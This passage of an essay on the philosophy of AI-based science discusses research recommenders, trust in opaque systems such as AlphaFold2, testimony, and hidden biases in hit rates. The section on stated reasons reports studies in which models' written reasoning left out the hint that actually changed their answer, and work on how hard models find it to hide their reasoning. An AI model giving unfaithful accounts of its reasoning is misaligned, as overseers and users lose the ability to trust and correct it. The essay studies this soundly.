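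The study tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, which newer models have since overtaken, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled the steps in the records. Ríos-García and colleagues also conclude that better software around a model cannot repair such failures, because the software accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation in success. But they compared only two simple frameworks. Station's agents recovered several times as many findings as other systems built on the same models, so the software around a model can matter a lot.

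### Predictions that change what they predict

All these tests leave out what happens once scientists act on a system's suggestions. Khosrowi argues that a research recommender is performative, meaning its predictions can change the outcomes they describe because people act on them. If an economic model predicts that a bank will run short of money, customers may withdraw their savings and cause the shortage. A forecast of a severe epidemic can have the opposite effect, because frightened people stay at home and fewer fall ill.

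Some scientists may take up a topic because a system recommends it, while others may avoid it because they expect many competitors to pursue it. Khosrowi objects that developers present these systems as predictors and so never have to say where they want to steer research. He doesn't object to the influence itself, since a recommender that never changed anyone's plans would be useless.

He distinguishes five possible effects of a recommender by comparing the discoveries scientists would pursue with and without one, and asking which are worth pursuing.

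| Effect | Pursued without the system? | Pursued with it? | Worth pursuing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Yes | Yes, but sooner | Either |
| Expansion | No | Yes | Yes |
| Misdirection | No | Yes | No |
| Foreclosure | Yes | No | Yes |
| Prevention | Yes | No | No |

A recommender trained on the medical literature of the early 1980s, which attributed stomach ulcers to acid and stress, would probably have ranked a bacterial cause low. If Marshall and Warren had taken its advice, that would have been foreclosure. The same recommender would have served medicine through prevention if it had led a hundred other doctors to abandon hopeless theories.

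Foreclosure and prevention are hard to study because they produce no papers. Even misdirection is hard to recognise, since a topic that yields nothing may still have been reasonable to pursue. Khosrowi admits that his scheme assumes an agreed measure of whether something is worth pursuing, which scientists rarely have.

### How accuracy can rise without better judgement

Developers usually test recommenders on papers that already exist, as in the Science4Cast contest. Nobody who wrote those papers had seen the predictions, so a high score means the recommender has learned something about how scientists choose what to study, and perhaps something about nature. Khosrowi calls this kind of prediction off-policy. Once scientists use the recommender, its predictions become on-policy, because the research it predicts depends partly on what it recommended.

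Imagine that a system recommends 100 topics, and that scientists would have studied 20 of them anyway. If nobody sees the list, its accuracy is 20%. Now suppose the system's owners publish the list, and researchers take up half of the other 80 topics. Scientists then study 20 + 40 = 60 of the topics, and measured accuracy triples to 60%. In general, if b is the share that scientists would have studied anyway and u is the share of the rest that they take up because of the list:

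measured accuracy = b + u × (1 − b)

The system's judgement has not improved, because the list is the same. If the owners had replaced the 80 topics with random ones and researchers had trusted the list just as much, accuracy would still have reached 60%. Accuracy can also fall for reasons unrelated to the quality of the list. If half of the scientists who would have studied the 20 topics avoided them for fear of competition, and nobody studied the other 80, accuracy would drop to 10%.

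The 60% figure, which counts correct predictions, also leaves out the projects that researchers gave up to staff and equip the 40 extra topics.

IdeaTaste could later run into this problem. Zhong and colleagues plan to keep scoring new proposals against what each community publishes next, and they acknowledge that some authors already write with a model's help. If scientists also start taking ideas from these models, the models' proposals will match the literature better even if the models' taste stays the same.

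### Novelty, and whose standards count

Khosrowi also doubts that recommenders can suggest anything very new. He expects systems trained on published work to be better at finding new combinations of familiar ideas than new ways to think about a phenomenon. If so, scientists who rely on them may pass over ideas that only a person would have had.

His evidence comes mostly from systems that carry out research, where some claims of novelty have not held up well. A-Lab's developers reported that their automated materials laboratory had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets, but other chemists questioned whether any of the materials were new. Another program's developers said it had discovered laws of physics from raw data without prior knowledge, and critics replied that the algorithm's design already included knowledge of physics. These cases are a good reason to check such claims carefully,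 but they don't show that a recommender could never propose a new concept.

The concern about standards seems stronger. Developers cannot train a program to predict whether an idea is worth pursuing, because nobody has recorded that. Instead, they train it on something they can observe, such as citations, ratings or whether two concepts appear together in a paper. All of these depend partly on money, contacts and fashion. A program might correctly predict that scientists will connect two ideas because well-funded institutions work on both, but this is little evidence that the connection is more promising than its rivals.

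*The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) scores papers with an "Academic Taste Index", which combines seven measures from bibliographic data using weights set by machine learning. The weights are the same for physics, mathematics, chemistry, biology, medicine and finance, although a mathematician and a doctor might reasonably want different things from a paper. The benchmark's developers hope that future research agents will use it to set priorities.

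Trehan and Chopra used authors' plans instead of citation counts for this reason. But they favoured papers from established research groups, so their standard reflects those groups' preferences. Some such choice is unavoidable. Khosrowi argues that developers should state which values a recommender promotes, the scientific community should agree to them, and someone should check whether the system does promote them. He thinks current systems fail the first of these requirements.

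### The developers' best reply

Developers can answer that they know the difference between a topic scientists are likely to study and one worth studying. Sourati and Evans report that their program, which can favour ideas experts would probably miss, made some suggestions that would have outperformed published discoveries. A system that favours such ideas would forecast scientists' choices poorly, but its developers would not consider that a failure.

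They can add that a program's recommendation will not make a material conduct electricity any better, even if it leads many scientists to study that material. If developers count how many suggestions hold up in the laboratory, rather than how many people adopt them, influence alone cannot raise the score. This answers the accuracy problem well, and it covers most of what people hope for from a tool that searches for drugs or materials.

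It is less helpful for choosing between questions. A suggestion can be correct and still not be worth a year of work. Khosrowi also points out that an idea isn't good just because people would have missed it. The low ratings for unmatched proposals in IdeaTaste support this, though Zhong and colleagues did not instruct their agents to look for neglected ideas.

Human advice has the same defects. When an eminent professor announces that a topic is about to take off, students and grants follow, which helps make the prediction come true. Khosrowi replies that automation spreads one set of biases across many laboratories at once, whereas professors disagree with each other. He also thinks that people can correct a program's biases more easily than a professor's. That is a reason both to test these systems thoroughly and to expect that developers could improve them.

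### A trial that could separate advice from influence

Khosrowi calls for experiments on what scientists would have done without a recommender. Such an experiment could start with laboratories about to choose a new project. Each would write down its plan and then be randomly assigned to one of three groups. The ranked-list group would receive a system's ten highest-ranked hypotheses for its area. The random-list group would receive ten hypotheses drawn at random from the same system's longer list, with equally polished explanations. The no-list group would carry on without any hypotheses from the system.

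Laboratories with a list would not know which kind of list they had, and all groups would have the same budget. After three years, outside judges who did not know which group each project came from would decide which projects had been worth their cost, including projects with negative results. The organisers would have to count each laboratory in its original group even if it had ignored its list, to avoid comparing laboratories that were enthusiastic about their lists with all the others.

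In the table, the percentages are invented and give the share of projects that the judges call worthwhile.

| Ranked list | Random list | No list | Most natural reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25% | 25% | The ranking is good advice |
| 35% | 35% | 25% | Any list helps, and the ranking adds nothing |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | If many laboratories switched projects, the lists had influence but no value |

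The organisers could also use the written plans to study foreclosure and prevention. They could take a random sample of the plans that laboratories dropped after seeing a list and pay other laboratories to carry them out. If many of those projects turned out well, the lists had been leading laboratories to drop good work.

Si and colleagues have shown that researchers will carry out ideas assigned to them at random, but a full trial would need many more than their 43 participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 40%, a trial would need about 150 laboratories in each group. To detect a rise from 25% to 30% with the same probability, it would need about 1,250 in each group. Because laboratories in the same field compete and copy each other, a trial to measure narrowing would have to assign whole fields to one group or another.

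Three years is also too short for some questions, and the judges would need their own standard. They could report whether the ranked list produced more of what they value, but a panel of doctors and a panel of physicists might disagree about whether the same trial had succeeded.

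## Is relying on an AI system like taking an expert's word?

When people can't measure whether advice is good, they usually go by who gave it. A doctoral student who takes up a problem because her supervisor recommends it has no proof that it is worth three years of work, but she has his record and his reasons, and she knows that he will have to face her if the project fails. Philosophers disagree about how much of this applies to AI systems. Most of their debate concerns systems that classify images or predict protein structures, where the case for relying on AI is fairly strong, but the case is much weaker for advice about what to study.

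### Koskinen's argument

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that AI doesn't fit a view that most philosophers of scientific collaboration share. She calls it the necessary trust view. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Scientists who work together depend on contributions that they often lack the expertise to check.
2. They can manage this dependence only by trusting each other, since mere reliance is not enough.
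3. Trust makes sense only towards agents who can take responsibility for what they do.
4. Some AI systems are so opaque that nobody, including their developers, can take full responsibility for how they work.
5. Scientists who depend on such a system are therefore in a position that the accepted view doesn't cover.

Hardwig's physicists depend on each other. They also need trust, because a colleague, unlike an instrument, can invent data or steal an idea before its author publishes it. A colleague also makes decisions that involve values. For instance, a toxicologist who can't tell whether a slide shows a tumour has to decide which mistake would be worse. Her co-authors won't look at every slide, so they trust her to decide in a way they would accept.

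This trust is not supposed to be blind. Scientists train newcomers, keep records and review each other's papers, all of which reduces the need for trust. It doesn't remove the need, because someone still has to trust the reviewers. (Machery, who thinks science can do without trust, would reject the argument at this point.)

The necessary trust view can account for ordinary instruments. Few biologists could explain the electronics of their microscopes, but somebody can, and the biologists trust that person. Koskinen compares this to crossing a bridge, where people trust the engineers and builders rather than the bridge.

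With some AI systems there is no such person. Humphreys distinguished ordinary opacity, which a user can overcome by learning, from essential opacity. A process is essentially opaque to people if the limits of the human mind prevent them from knowing everything about it that matters. Koskinen's example is a small, colourful patch that Tom Brown and colleagues designed in 2018. When they put it in a photograph, image classifiers labelled the scene a toaster, whatever else was in the picture. Developers can now guard against the trick, but nobody entirely understands why it works. A scientist would notice if a program labelled a seagull a toaster, but she could easily miss an equally serious mistake that looked less absurd.

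Koskinen limits her argument to systems whose output scientists use to justify a claim. She sees no problem if a system only suggests a hypothesis that scientists then test without relying on an opaque system.

### Reliability instead of trust

One response is that scientists never needed to see inside the machine, a position Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended in 2018 as computational reliabilism. It builds on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Most people can't explain how their eyes work, but they are still justified in believing that there is a chair in front of them.

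Durán and Formanek apply this to computer simulations and list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. The first is verification and validation, in which scientists check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements. The other three are whether the results survive changes to the assumptions, how similar programs have performed in the past, and the knowledge of experts. People can inspect all of this evidence because it lies outside the opaque computation.

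Koskinen accepts that computational reliabilism describes current practice well. She objects that Durán and Formanek don't separate trust from reliance or ask who is responsible for the program, so their account doesn't fit the necessary trust view. That is true, but a defender of their account could answer that philosophers should change the necessary trust view. Koskinen responds that the arguments for that view are too strong to ignore. Those arguments are strong when they concern colleagues, who can lie and steal, but it is less obvious that they apply to a program.

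Koskinen also considers whether a scientist and her program could count as a single agent, with the scientist taking responsibility for both. Andy Clark, a philosopher known for arguing that tools can become part of a person's mind, points out that people don't monitor their own memory either. Koskinen replies that scientists don't trust memory unconditionally. Historians, for example, question recollections offered as evidence because they know how often memory fails.

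### Peters on responsibility

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, accepts that scientists need to trust each other, but denies that a person must fully understand a tool to take responsibility for it. He uses a weaker notion of responsibility, in which developers take responsibility for a system if they can design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and works reliably.

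His first example is a three-year-old, whose brain is more complex than any existing AI system. The child's parents often have no idea why he does what he does, but they are still commonly liable if he damages something. This shows that people can be responsible for what they don't understand, but Koskinen needs a different kind of responsibility. Scientists who use a classifier want someone to vouch for its results, and a parent who pays for a broken window isn't vouching for anything the child says.

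The second example is better. Researchers are opaque too, since nobody is aware of all the assumptions and mental processes behind their own conclusions. If responsibility required full understanding, no scientist could take responsibility for their own work, which is absurd.

Koskinen already answered this comparison in her paper, and she kept to her conclusion in a rejoinder to Peters. In science, the justification of a claim doesn't have to resemble the thinking that led to it. A chemist might think of a molecule's structure in a dream, but she would support it in her paper with measurements that anyone can examine. When scientists accept a claim because a classifier produced it, they may have no such independent justification and have to rely on the opaque process itself.

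Peters thinks this flatters human scientists. They often make up plausible reasons after the fact without realising it, and their colleagues accept these reasons if they fit the data. Software that explains an AI system's output does much the same. But he admits that people can bring their later behaviour into line with the reasons they gave, whereas an AI system's developers would have to make that correction for it.

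In his view, scientific communities introduced checklists, training and replication precisely because human minds are opaque, and developers and independent auditors could set up equivalents for AI. He also worries that if nobody can take full responsibility for an opaque system, as Koskinen argues, the companies developing it have an excuse to test it less thoroughly.

Peters seems to be right that full transparency was never the reason scientists could trust one another. But he concedes that developers and scientists haven't yet agreed on rules for recording how they designed a system, why they consider it suitable for a task and how others should audit it. His reply therefore shows that the necessary trust view could cover AI-based science, but that much work remains before it does.

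He also points out that many machine learning programs, such as simple regressions and decision trees, aren't opaque, and that they often perform as well as complex ones. This applies to the ranking rule in the Chalmers yeast laboratory, which is a linear regression, but not to research recommenders built on language models, which have no transparent substitute.

### The AlphaFold2 counterexample

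Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, tests Koskinen's argument against a case from scientific practice. AlphaFold2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, is a deep neural network. Biologists rely on it even though nobody can spell out everything it learned in training. Ortmann concludes that scientists can depend on an opaque system without trusting it, provided someone has convincingly established by experiment that it is reliable for the task at hand.

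The evidence for AlphaFold2's accuracy is unusually good. Every two years, the organisers of a contest called CASP collect proteins whose structures other scientists have measured but not yet published, so contestants can't look up the answers. The organisers give them only the amino acid sequences and compare their predictions with the measured structures. In 2020, according to the AlphaFold team's own paper in *Nature*, the median error in the position of a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. For scale, a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

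Ortmann's account still requires trustworthy researchers to have evaluated the system properly, so a biologist who relies on AlphaFold2 is trusting the people who tested it. Koskinen wanted someone who could answer for how the system works, while Ortmann accepts someone who can answer for its performance. Ortmann's requirement seems enough for most uses of a protein structure. A patient who takes an aspirin likewise needs honest clinical trials, but she doesn't need a chemist who can follow every reaction in her body.

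Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, offer a different reply to Ortmann. They grant that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but they think science also aims at understanding. When a physicist depends on a colleague, someone in the community has the understanding, and others can question that person. If no human understands an AI system's output, there is nobody to question. This is a reason to keep studying a protein after AlphaFold has predicted its structure, but not a reason to doubt the prediction.

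There is also a dispute about whether the predictions count as knowledge. Zakharova (2025), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, sets out three claims that can't all be true:

- AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge.
- Predictions are not scientific knowledge unless they can be derived from established scientific principles.
- Scientific knowledge can't be strongly opaque.

Zakharova gives up the last one. In her view, AlphaFold uses implicit principles that count as scientific knowledge even though people can't read them, as long as scientists properly integrate its results into their collective work. She goes further than Hardwig, who suggests that a group can know what no single member knows, because here it may be that no member ever knows the principles.

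### Neither an instrument nor an expert

Ortmann's conclusion depends on what a good test result can establish. Duede (2022) argues in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that three familiar grounds for relying on something do not apply to deep learning, the family of methods behind AlphaFold and language models.

The first is a track record. Developers test a model on data it didn't see in training, and a high score can look like an excellent record even though models with the same score can behave very differently in use. Suppose two programs each read 95% of a hospital's scans correctly. At another hospital with a different scanner, one might get 94% right and the other 70%, and the original test wouldn't have revealed the difference. Rare cases make this worse, since in many fields they occur more often than a bell curve would suggest. Because the models are opaque, scientists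 usually can't tell by inspecting them which one has learned something that will hold elsewhere.

We trust instruments because of the physical process that makes them work, as well as their track record. A Geiger counter works because radiation knocks electrons loose in a gas, which sets off a measurable current. Galileo couldn't have explained how his lenses bent light, but a physical process connected the image to the moon, and it worked the same way every night. A deep learning model is a mathematical function that runs on a computer, and it has no such connection to the thing it describes.

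Other instruments carry out a procedure based on a theory. A program that simulates a double pendulum, for example, solves equations by methods that mathematicians understand. The calculation may be too long for anyone to check, but people know its principles and when those principles apply. People can read every number in a trained network and still not find a principle they could assess in the same way.

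A physicist may believe that a theorem is true because a respected mathematician says so and referees have checked her proof. Duede calls these higher-order reasons. They are acceptable only because somebody can evaluate the first-order reason, which is the proof itself. He is willing to suppose that a model has reasons for its output, but he argues that nobody can evaluate them. The methods available when he wrote estimate how the output would change if the input changed, which is not how scientists find out a colleague's reasons.

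Duede thinks that reliance on deep learning can be justified in a new way, by observing and experimenting on the models themselves, so he disagrees with Ortmann less than he first appears to. AlphaFold2 has been tested blind on new proteins, and it reports how confident it is in each part of a structure. Crystallographers have also used its predictions as starting models and checked whether they fit the data. Duede's warning therefore applies less directly to AlphaFold2 than to systems supported only by a benchmark result, as most research recommenders are.

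### Taking a language model's word

Language models differ from the systems Duede had in mind because their output includes reasons in ordinary sentences. Suppose a biologist reads in a model's output that she should test whether a certain compound blocks an enzyme. She also reads that two papers report related effects, that the compound will probably work, and that this test is the best use of her next month. If a colleague told her this, it would be testimony. Philosophers have three main theories of when a listener is justified in accepting testimony, and these theories lead to different conclusions about the model.

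Reductionists, who follow David Hume, hold that a listener needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these can't all come from more testimony. A machine could in principle meet this standard. The biologist could look up twenty of the model's citations in an afternoon and count how many are accurate. Over a longer period, she could count how many of its predictions about compounds hold up in the laboratory. But she can't build a comparable record for its claims about the best use of a month. Companies also replace their models every few months, so a record may be for a model she can no longer use.

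Many scientists seem to behave like reductionists. Gautam and Choi report that the researchers they watched came to trust AI tools gradually, by checking the logic of the output. The tools' confident tone made it hard to tell how uncertain an answer was, so participants limited their use of AI when judging whether a paper was relevant or correct.

Anti-reductionists, who follow Thomas Reid, think that people may believe what others tell them unless they have grounds for doubt, since otherwise children could never learn enough to start checking anyone. Reid defended this view on the grounds that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe each other. His defence is hard to extend to a language model, which learned from human text and from ratings of its answers. Fluency is also poor evidence of a model's competence, since a model writes as smoothly about a fabricated dataset as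 about a real one.

Even if the biologist were entitled at first to give the model the benefit of the doubt, she would soon lose that right, because she knows that such systems have invented results. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) describes AI as the newest member of a network in which people and instruments already depend on each other, and recommends vigilance towards all of them. In practice, a vigilant anti-reductionist and a reductionist would do much the same checking.

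On the assurance theory, which Richard Moran and others have developed, testimony is like a promise. A speaker who tells someone that something is true offers a guarantee, and the listener has grounds to complain if it turns out to be worthless. On this theory, a language model can't testify. As Heidari and Mohseni put it, current AI systems don't answer to professional norms and have no reputation at stake, although their developers can be held to account. Developers could in principle give the guarantee themselves, but their terms of use usually disclaim responsibility for accuracy. The biologist is then roughly in the position of someone who has found an anonymous note, though it may be a very useful one. If she puts the model's hypothesis in a grant application, she gives the funder the guarantee herself.

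Bell, in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, suggests a way to use theories of testimony without settling whether AI systems can testify. People can treat the system *as if* it were a human speaker, as physicists use one thing as a model of another, and use words such as "honest" only within that comparison. This is sensible as long as people keep track of where the comparison fails. A language model's output does not come with the guarantee of truth that a human speaker gives.

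All three theories apply only while the biologist is taking someone's word. If she reads the two papers and finds that they support the hypothesis, she has the evidence herself, and the source of the suggestion no longer matters to her belief. Having papers to check is an advantage over a bare prediction from AlphaFold. But she can't judge from the papers alone whether the experiment is the best use of her month. She would also need to see which alternatives the model left out and why.

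### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether a model's stated reasons are the ones that produced its output. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. When the model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because it had used the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint.

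Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations included what had changed the answer in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%. In the rest, the explanations gave reasons for the answer but left this out. Claude's unfaithful explanations were longer on average than its faithful ones.

Another study from Anthropic that year, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked inside a model as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another computed its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as taught in school.

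These models are now old, and the tests were not much like choosing a hypothesis. However, in 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that models have much more trouble hiding their reasoning when a task is too hard to do without writing out the steps. Because those steps are part of the work, an agent that plans a long experiment may leave a fairly trustworthy record of its reasoning. But a model can pick the better of two short proposals without writing anything down first, and the AI co-scientist's tournament collects this kind of verdict.

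The order effects that Trehan and Chopra found are another reason for suspicion. If a model's choice between two research plans changed when their order was swapped, its explanation would presumably still cite the merits of the chosen plan. Those merits were the same in both orders, so they can't fully explain the choice.

People do this too, which is a point in Peters's favour. In a 1970s experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, none of them mentioned the pair's position.

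So unfaithful reasons don't separate machines from people. Whether a model's reasons are faithful hardly matters for judging if a hypothesis is plausible, because the biologist can assess the argument on its merits. It does matter if she wants to correct the advice. Suppose the model's stated reason for recommending a compound is its low price, when in fact the recommendation depends on how many papers mention the compound. She tells the model that price doesn't matter, and it recommends another much-studied compound and gives a new reason. She could also misjudge when to rely on it next time. Colleagues can mislead each other in the same way, but a colleague who has said in public that cost is decisive is under some pressure to act accordingly.

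### From protein structures to research questions

Structural biologists could test AlphaFold2's reliability because they agreed on a standard. They had measured structures to compare with the predictions, an accepted measure of the distance between the two, and a supply of new proteins that the program hadn't been trained on. Two laboratories that disagreed about a prediction could measure the protein. There is no comparable measurement of whether a question is worth studying, so a system's advice about what to study can't be tested in this way.

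Ortmann's conclusion covers only part of the advice that a research recommender gives. This is an inference from his condition that someone must establish reliability for a given context. The division is between the two parts of expected epistemic gain, the probability of success and the size of the gain. Scientists can test the probabilities. If a system gives 200 hypotheses a 30% chance each and about 60 of them hold up in the laboratory, its estimates are accurate on average, and it doesn't matter that nobody can follow the computation. Scientists can also check its cost estimates against the bills.

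Testing a hypothesis can show whether it is true, but not how much was gained by studying it. Suppose a system ranks a hypothesis about a rare disease above one about a common crop pest, and both turn out to be true. No further experiment would show whether that order was right, because it depends on how much people care about patients, harvests and theories, and on what else they could have done with the money.

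A defender of Ortmann could reply that a community can choose a standard, such as the verdict of a panel of judges after three years, as in the trial proposed above. Researchers could then measure how reliably a system picks projects that the panel will approve, which would make such systems much easier to assess. But the result would show only that the system is reliable by that panel's standard. A scientist who rejects the standard would have no reason to follow the system's advice, whereas nobody can reject the measured shape of a protein in this way.

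People can easily forget this limit once a system has a good reputation. Lee (2026), in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, warns that scientists have often used a sign of credibility from one setting for a purpose it doesn't fit, and that AI tools for evaluating research are especially prone to this. A laboratory would make this mistake if it used the AI co-scientist's Elo ratings, which did well on multiple-choice science questions, as a guide to which hypotheses are worth its time.

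According to *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026), research on how people use advice from software mostly explains how users come to trust a system and what they do as a result. It is much less helpful for judging whether they should rely on a particular recommendation.

Human experts have no measured reliability at choosing questions either, and scientists have followed their advice for centuries. But scientists have been able to question the adviser and hold the advice against her later. Koskinen's premises about trust seem to apply best to choosing questions, even though she exempts systems that only suggest hypotheses. Her case for trust included the value judgements that scientists make on each other's behalf, and deciding what deserves a year of work consists largely of such judgements. When a professor talks her department into a fashionable dead end, her colleagues can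 demand an explanation and discount her next recommendations. They can also stop using a program whose suggestions lead them into one, but they will have to get any explanation from the people who built it or chose to follow it.

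## Does hidden reasoning matter if every hypothesis is tested?

Koskinen's argument does not apply to AI systems that only suggest hypotheses, because scientists then test the suggestions by other means. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, builds a general defence of opaque models on much the same idea. The defence works well when tests are cheap and don't depend on the model. It is less reassuring about research agendas, because scientists learn only about the hypotheses they test.

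### Finding an idea and justifying it

Since Hans Reichenbach's work in 1938, philosophers have separated the context of discovery, in which people arrive at an idea, from the context of justification, in which they give reasons for accepting it. Duede argues that a model's opacity does harm only in the context of justification. If scientists present a model's output as a finding, someone has to evaluate the reasons for it, and opacity makes that impossible. If the output only directs their attention, they can justify the eventual finding without mentioning the model.

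His first case comes from mathematics, where a knot is a closed loop in space. An invariant is a property that doesn't change when someone bends the loop without cutting it. One invariant, the signature, is a whole number that mathematicians calculate by algebra. Others describe the geometry of the space around the knot. Mathematicians had imagined a connection between the two kinds but did not know precisely what it was.

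A team of mathematicians and AI researchers trained a neural network to predict the signature from the geometric invariants. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for chance, so the two were probably connected. The team then measured how strongly each input affected the network's errors and found three that had the largest effect. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) recounts that the team trained a second network on these three alone to check that they carried most of the information.

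The mathematicians did the rest. The three numbers describe a doughnut-shaped surface around the knot, on which one path (μ) circles the strand and another (λ) runs along it. If one writes both paths as complex numbers, the real part of their ratio gives a new quantity, the natural slope:

slope(K) = Re(λ/μ)

The slope turned out to be close to twice the signature. For a knot that mathematicians label 12a52, the slope is about −18.6 and the signature is −8, so twice the signature is −16. An obvious guess is that the gap never exceeds a fixed multiple of the knot's volume. Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, showed that this is false by twisting three strands of a knot to produce counterexamples. They proved a weaker statement instead, in which c is a constant and σ is the signature:

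|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c × vol(K) / inj(K)³

The extra term, inj(K), is small when the space around the knot contains a very short loop, so the formula allows a larger gap for such knots. The proof constructs a surface whose edge is the knot and applies an older theorem to it. A mathematician can check every step without knowing that anyone used a neural network.

One could object that measuring the effect of each input made the network less opaque. Duede replies that the team could have found the same three inputs by trying different combinations. That is true, but either way the mathematicians learned what the prediction depended on. A laboratory with a ranked list of hypotheses often doesn't know what the ranking depends on.

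Similarly, in *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences*, Kaiser, Wu and colleagues (2024) would let an AI system remain a black box if it produced a mathematical theory that people could read and test.

### The aftershock case

Duede's second case concerns earthquakes. Seismologists can describe how large aftershocks tend to be and how quickly they die away, but have more trouble predicting where they will happen. In 2018, Phoebe DeVries and colleagues trained a network to predict which small areas around an earthquake would have aftershocks in the following year. They scored it by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random area with an aftershock above a random area without one. Guessing scores 0.5. The network scored 0.85, and a standard theory based on changes in stress scored 0.58.

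The researchers then compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found that three measures of stress explained nearly all of the predictions. According to Duede, geophysicists had not considered these measures relevant, so the network led them to a better theory. The support for that theory comes from physics and from the theory's own predictions.

The network probably deserves less credit than this. Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, point out that members of the same team had already reported an AUC of about 0.85 for these measures in 2017. Mignan and Broccardo also reached 0.85 with a single artificial neuron that had two adjustable numbers, while the network had 13,451. When they replaced stress with distance from the fault and the average slip along it, they reached 0.86. (Brendan Meade, the senior author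 of the 2018 paper, published a reply, as Mignan notes in *Forecasting aftershocks*.)

Duede's logical point still holds, since the theory's support doesn't depend on the network. But the case is poor evidence that an opaque model helped scientists see something they had missed, because the network looked impressive next to a weak theory and the researchers already had a better alternative.

The distinction between discovery and justification can also be used to excuse careless checking. Rajiv Shah, a data scientist, wrote to *Nature* about the 2018 paper because he suspected data leakage, in which information from the test data gets into the training data and inflates the score. In *Stand Up for Best Practices*, published by Towards Data Science, he says the journal saw no need for a correction because the researchers were mainly using machine learning as a "tool to extract insight into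 the natural world". This is only Shah's account, but the reasoning he describes is weak. The researchers took the network's hints seriously because of its score, so an inflated score would matter even if the network only provided inspiration.

### What a hit rate leaves out

Duede holds that a model's record of accurate predictions is enough to guide what scientists pursue. An invented example shows what such a record can leave out. A laboratory has 1,000 candidate compounds, 40 of which would work, though nobody knows this number. It can run only 20 tests, so it tests the 20 compounds the system ranks highest, and 10 of them work. The hit rate is 50%, compared with a base rate of 4%. Twenty random tests would have found about one working compound, so the laboratory has good reason to be pleased.

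However, 30 good compounds remain among the 980 that nobody tested, and the laboratory can't learn this from its 20 tests. Its hit rate would be 50% whether there had been 10, 40 or 200 good compounds at the start, but it would have found 100% of them in the first case, 25% in the second and 5% in the third.

The laboratory could test some of the remaining compounds at random. About one in 33 is good, so finding three would take about 98 tests, nearly five times the original budget. Testing the next 98 compounds on the system's list would probably find more. A laboratory that only wants working compounds therefore has little reason to sample at random, since doing so would mainly teach it about the ranking.

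The search that found the antibiotic halicin looked much like this. In *A deep learning approach to antibiotic discovery*, Stokes, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained a network on 2,335 compounds, 120 of which stopped the bacterium *E. coli* from growing. They then used it to rank a library of drugs and tested the top 99 that were not in the training data. Of these, 51 worked. They also tested the 63 compounds with the lowest scores, and two worked.

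This is a better check than most laboratories make, and it shows that the scores were informative. But it leaves out the middle of the list. If compounds there worked as often as those at the bottom, every thousand would include about 30 more that worked.

Halicin ranked 89th, so it only just made the list. Stokes and colleagues also ranked the library with five other models, and four of them placed halicin between 273rd and 1,987th. A laboratory that had tested the top 99 from any of those four would have missed halicin and could not have learned this from its results. Stokes and colleagues count this in favour of their model, but they compared the models on a compound they already knew to be good, and the other models may have ranked different good compounds higher.

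A defender of Duede could reply that people miss good candidates too, and that the laboratory would have found even fewer without the system. That is a fair reply for one laboratory, although its own chemists might have picked some of the 30 missed compounds, which is the loss Khosrowi calls foreclosure. The reply is weaker when many laboratories rely on the same system, because they would all miss the same 30.

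### A bias that the tests don't expose

The missed candidates may also have something in common. Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, found a bias toward popular choices in research that uses organic compounds called amines to make crystals. The most popular 17% of the amines appeared in 79% of the published structures. They ran 548 experiments with randomly chosen conditions to test whether the popular amines worked better. They got at least one good crystal from 17 of 27 popular amines and from 21 of 28 unpopular or unused ones, so the popular amines did no better.

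They then trained one model on experiments that people had chosen and another on the random experiments. In a new set of 110 reactions, 41 succeeded. The model trained on human choices predicted 46% of the successes, and the one trained on random experiments predicted 85%, although it had learned from fewer reactions. The test reactions were also random, which probably favoured the second model.

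In a further test, they tried reactions for which only one of the models predicted success. For the two amines where both models made such predictions, 16 of the 20 reactions predicted by the model trained on human choices succeeded, compared with 12 of 20 for the other model. For six other amines, the model trained on human choices made no such predictions, while the other model led to at least one success with each. A chemist who compared only hit rates would therefore have preferred the model trained on human choices, even though it overlooked more successful reactions.

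A random sample can expose a bias like this, but a small one may not. Suppose the 980 untested compounds include a chemical family with 100 members, 12 of which are good, and the system ranks the whole family low. A random sample of 98 would include about ten members of the family. It would have roughly a 28% chance of including none of the good ones, and a single success would look like luck.

If a chemist already suspected the family, she could test 30 of its members and would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one good compound. Hidden reasoning matters here because she has to guess which family to check. If she could read the ranking rule, she could see that it penalised this one. Retraining the system on the laboratory's results wouldn't help much, because those results include no members of the family.

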